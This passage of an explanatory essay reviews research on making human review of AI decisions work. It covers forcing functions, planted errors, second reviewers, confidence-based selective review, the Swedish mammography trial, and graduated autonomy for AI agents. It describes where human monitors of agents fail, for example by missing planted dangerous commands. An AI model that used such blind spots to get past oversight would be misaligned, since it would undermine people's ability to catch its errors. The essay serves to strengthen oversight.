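The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, since humans are often less accurate than machines and no easier to question. Huq would prefer a right to a well-tested machine decision. But a well-tested system still makes mistakes, and someone needs the authority to correct them. A person can do that after the decision without approving every case beforehand.

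None of this helps when a decision can't be undone. A missile strike can't be corrected later, whereas an insurer can still pay a bill after seven months. Irreversible decisions have to be checked beforehand, and accountability afterwards depends on publishing what the people involved knew, which the Pentagon has not yet done for Minab.

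## Trials of ways to make human review work better

Human review of a decision that can't be undone has to work the first time. Researchers have tested several ways to improve human review, mostly in short experiments and once in a trial with more than 100,000 women. Some common recommendations, such as regular breaks for people who review AI agents, are still only proposals.

### Answering before the AI does

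Hospitals and airlines use checklists and deliberate pauses to stop people from acting on a first impression. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. The simplest version for AI hides the system's answer until reviewers have given their own, so that they don't anchor on it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These three forcing functions worked about equally well.

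| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think raised their number of right answers more than threefold when the AI was wrong, but they still did far worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the participants also relied less on the AI's correct suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages in the table imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right.

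That loss matters more as the AI improves. If the same rates held for an AI that erred once in 100 suggestions, forcing would correct about 0.2 decisions in every 100 and turn about five correct ones into mistakes. It would be worthwhile only if missing an AI error did roughly 25 times as much harm as getting wrong a decision the AI had right, which could easily be the case for a command that could delete a live database.

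Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, studied what happens when reviewers see the AI's view after giving their own answer. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI was right about the first two and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

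The people who had judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of them then chose the right answer, compared with 34% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's view, and 67 of the 150 chose "medium" from the options of high, medium and low. The wrong assessment seems to have made people doubt themselves more often than it convinced them.

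The answer a reviewer gives before seeing the AI's assessment is therefore worth keeping, even if the reviewer later changes it. Mitchell and colleagues note that recording it creates an audit trail. An organisation could also send a case to another person when the first answer and the AI disagree, though Agudo and colleagues didn't test this. Answering first also had a drawback in their experiment. When the AI was right, 63% of the people who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone.

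Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The meal experiment hinted at the same pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions, including the choice of replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* also reports no known test of forcing functions against a chatbot that manipulates people over a long conversation, which is where AI persuasion had its largest effects.

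The meal experiment gave mixed evidence for the claim, often made by researchers, that users dislike being forced to think. People rated the system as more complex with a forcing function (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but they were not significantly less willing to use it. People who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its approval screen by user ratings could easily pick the wrong one.

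Designers can also make checking easier, instead of making acceptance harder. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For a coding agent, showing a passing test for each changed file would meet that condition better than adding three paragraphs of reasoning.

### Planted errors, breaks and feedback

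A forcing function acts on one decision, but a reviewer may make thousands. Airport security has long used planted errors to monitor screeners' attention over many decisions. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. This practice shows that planting errors is feasible in a busy workplace, but its wide use isn't evidence that it makes screeners more accurate.

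Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors among the proposals that AI agents send for review. Reviewers who miss them would get a break, a different task or retraining. Suppose a reviewer handles 400 proposals a day and one in 100 is planted. After two and a half working weeks, they have seen 50 planted errors. If they caught 40, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. An employer could therefore notice a fall from 80% to 40%, but not from 80% to 75%.

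A reviewer's score on planted errors covers only the kinds of error that were planted. The workers who checked emissions figures caught most misspellings but missed most accounting errors, so a test that planted only misspellings would have overstated how well they caught errors. The score must also take account of false alarms, as must a bonus for catching planted errors. The software must intercept each planted action so that it doesn't run even if the reviewer approves it.

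Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. They would separate roles so that the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from its approval. A developer who approves a coding agent's actions always has a stake in the approval, because they want the job finished. These ideas are plausible, but for people who review AI agents they remain proposals.

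Feedback on outcomes looked promising in the reanalysis of earlier human–AI experiments, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that it can fail even when immediate and complete. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease and saw the result after every patient. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it.

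The physicians still generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results. One likely reason is that the labels influenced whom they treated, and therefore the results they saw. If a physician treats 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 18 of the 30 others, about 18 recover in the first group and 15 in the second, which seems to confirm the AI's labels. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group. In a second experiment the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians didn't realise that either.

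Reviewers of AI proposals rarely get such complete feedback. An employer who wants them to learn from outcomes may have to make the comparison for them in a table of results by type of case, an approach Vinas and colleagues didn't test.

### When a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer is an old way to improve human review. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German breast screening programme, where two radiologists read every mammogram independently and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow.

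If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error only 4% of the time. If both make exactly the same misses, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. Let m be the share that each reviewer misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Errors that both miss |
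|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Two reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors when one influences the other or when both see the AI's verdict before deciding. They can avoid this if each answers without seeing the AI's verdict or the other's answer. The EU's AI Act similarly requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches separately.

Keeping reviewers apart doesn't help if some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easy errors, which make up three-quarters of the total, and 65% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall, but two separate reviewers both miss about 11%, nearly three times the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening detected only about 70% to 72% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite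 double reading. Cancers that are hard for every reader to spot may be part of the reason, though other missed cancers had probably not become visible yet.

Hard cases need a reviewer who sees something different or looks in a different way. The same paper describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which an AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. The AI's mistakes presumably differed enough from the radiologists' for its reading to help, and hiding its results kept the radiologists' mistakes separate from its own.

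Two copies of the same language model would be a poor choice by this standard, since they probably share most of their blind spots. Even the human testers and the AI classifier in Anthropic's study of planted commands shared some blind spots.

A second reviewer also creates more false alarms if either reviewer can stop a proposal. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject nearly 10%. In a consensus conference, reviewers discuss disagreements before anybody acts on them, which limits false alarms but takes still more of the reviewers' time.

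### Sending people the cases where they add most

Reviewers left to themselves often try to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many went through every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. Some focused on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the mistakes are unlikely to be there.

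Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer suggested that escalating everything can let more harm through, but it used assumed numbers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested selective review with real people at Google DeepMind. The study checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, people's ratings replaced the AI's.

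| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Every cut-off they tried in a range below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone.

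Raters' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of help they received. In a set of ten parallel experiments, raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did no worse on those it had misjudged. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. An approval screen based on this result would show the file an agent read or the log it relied on, but not its recommendation.

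The evidence stopped helping as the raters gained practice and their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Practice may also explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since the raters behind the second figure worked later and some had taken part before. A team that designs its review process around new staff should test it again after a few months.

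### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for varying the amount of human review from case to case comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

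| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement can't come from radiologists simply recalling more women, because the false-alarm rate was the same in both groups. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two.

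The cancers that appeared between screenings are an important check, because a test can look sensitive by finding growths that would never have caused harm. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. The trial was large enough to show that AI wasn't much worse on this measure, but the small improvement could be chance. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, the gap between 82 and 93 should have been far wider. Some were probably slower-growing, and a few may have been harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and treats this as a sign of real benefit.

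The trial compared two whole systems, so it can't show which part of the AI-supported system made the difference. But it had several advantages that most approval prompts lack. Researchers set the cut-off for a second reader using earlier measurements of how the software scored known cancers. The readers were radiologists, who knew what a cancer looks like and could disagree with the software. Every woman in the trial completed two years of follow-up, which revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. Follow-up couldn't improve the original readings, but it was needed to show that leaving most mammograms to one reader was safe.

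A low score from the software reduced the number of human readers from two to one, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. In the DeepMind experiments, a high confidence score reduced the number of human readers to zero.

### Approving plans and limits instead of single actions

Some designers want people to make fewer and larger decisions, and agent platforms have partly moved this way. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple approval or hand control back so that the person can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose which actions need review by a person, who can then approve, edit or reject them.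 The option to edit lets reviewers amend a proposal, which they cannot do in the basic setter model.

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but that doesn't show that they catch more errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 214 people did five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before the final review, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, some had to work out what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some were asked no questions.

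People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who had no questions, so it isn't clear that the questions helped. An adjusted analysis in the same paper reverses the result for accuracy, but it also reverses the effect of the planted errors, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by how helpful people say it is.

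A limit, unlike a plan, caps the loss even if nobody is paying attention. If the payment system lets an agent spend up to €100 a day without asking, and every purchase is wrong but nobody notices for 30 days, the loss is at most €3,000. A person can take an hour to choose such a limit, whereas checking each purchase would mean a decision every few minutes. But the limit must describe the harm correctly, and a standing rule that allows any Python command does not.

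Many developers and regulators also favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals once it has proved reliable. It is easy to underestimate how much evidence this requires. If an agent completes 300 actions and reviewers find no bad ones, its true error rate is probably below 1%, assuming they would have noticed any bad action. If they notice only 14% of bad actions, like the testers who faced planted dangerous commands, the same record rules out only error rates above about 7%. An agent can therefore gain autonomy because its reviewers missed its errors. The employer could plant errors to measure the reviewers' detection rate, then use that rate to correct the agent's record.

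The problem returns when the agent is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the mammography software. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the update would cut the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist from about 13% to under 7%. The hospital would have had to test the new version to learn that it was an improvement.

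### Checking the cases that nobody reviews

Selective review saves people's attention by having something else handle routine cases, but deciding which cases are routine is a new form of pre-selection. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI alone got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were in sentences the AI was confident about, which human raters never saw, so even better raters could not have corrected them. In the best version, which was 91.3% accurate, these 125 errors still made up about three-quarters of those remaining.

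The confidence score came from repeated runs of the same model, so it is good at finding cases where the model gives inconsistent judgements but cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. If the AI relies on a web page that is out of date, all 50 judgements may agree, and the sentence then never reaches a person. An old database entry for a school could pass such a filter just as easily.

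The mammography software has a similar weakness. With either version, fewer than half of the cancers that appeared between screenings had received the top score. The Swedish rule would have sent the rest to a single radiologist. Some of these cancers would have been invisible to any number of radiologists, so using only one may add few missed cancers, but those would be in patients the software rated low-risk.

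An organisation can look for these errors by having people review a random sample of the cases that the system decided on its own. In the DeepMind data, about 7.6% of the confident judgements were wrong, so careful experts who checked 100 of them would find seven or eight errors. If one in 1,000 were wrong, they would need to check about 3,000 to find three. The system must have no control over which cases are selected, and the experts shouldn't see the AI's verdict until they have recorded their own.
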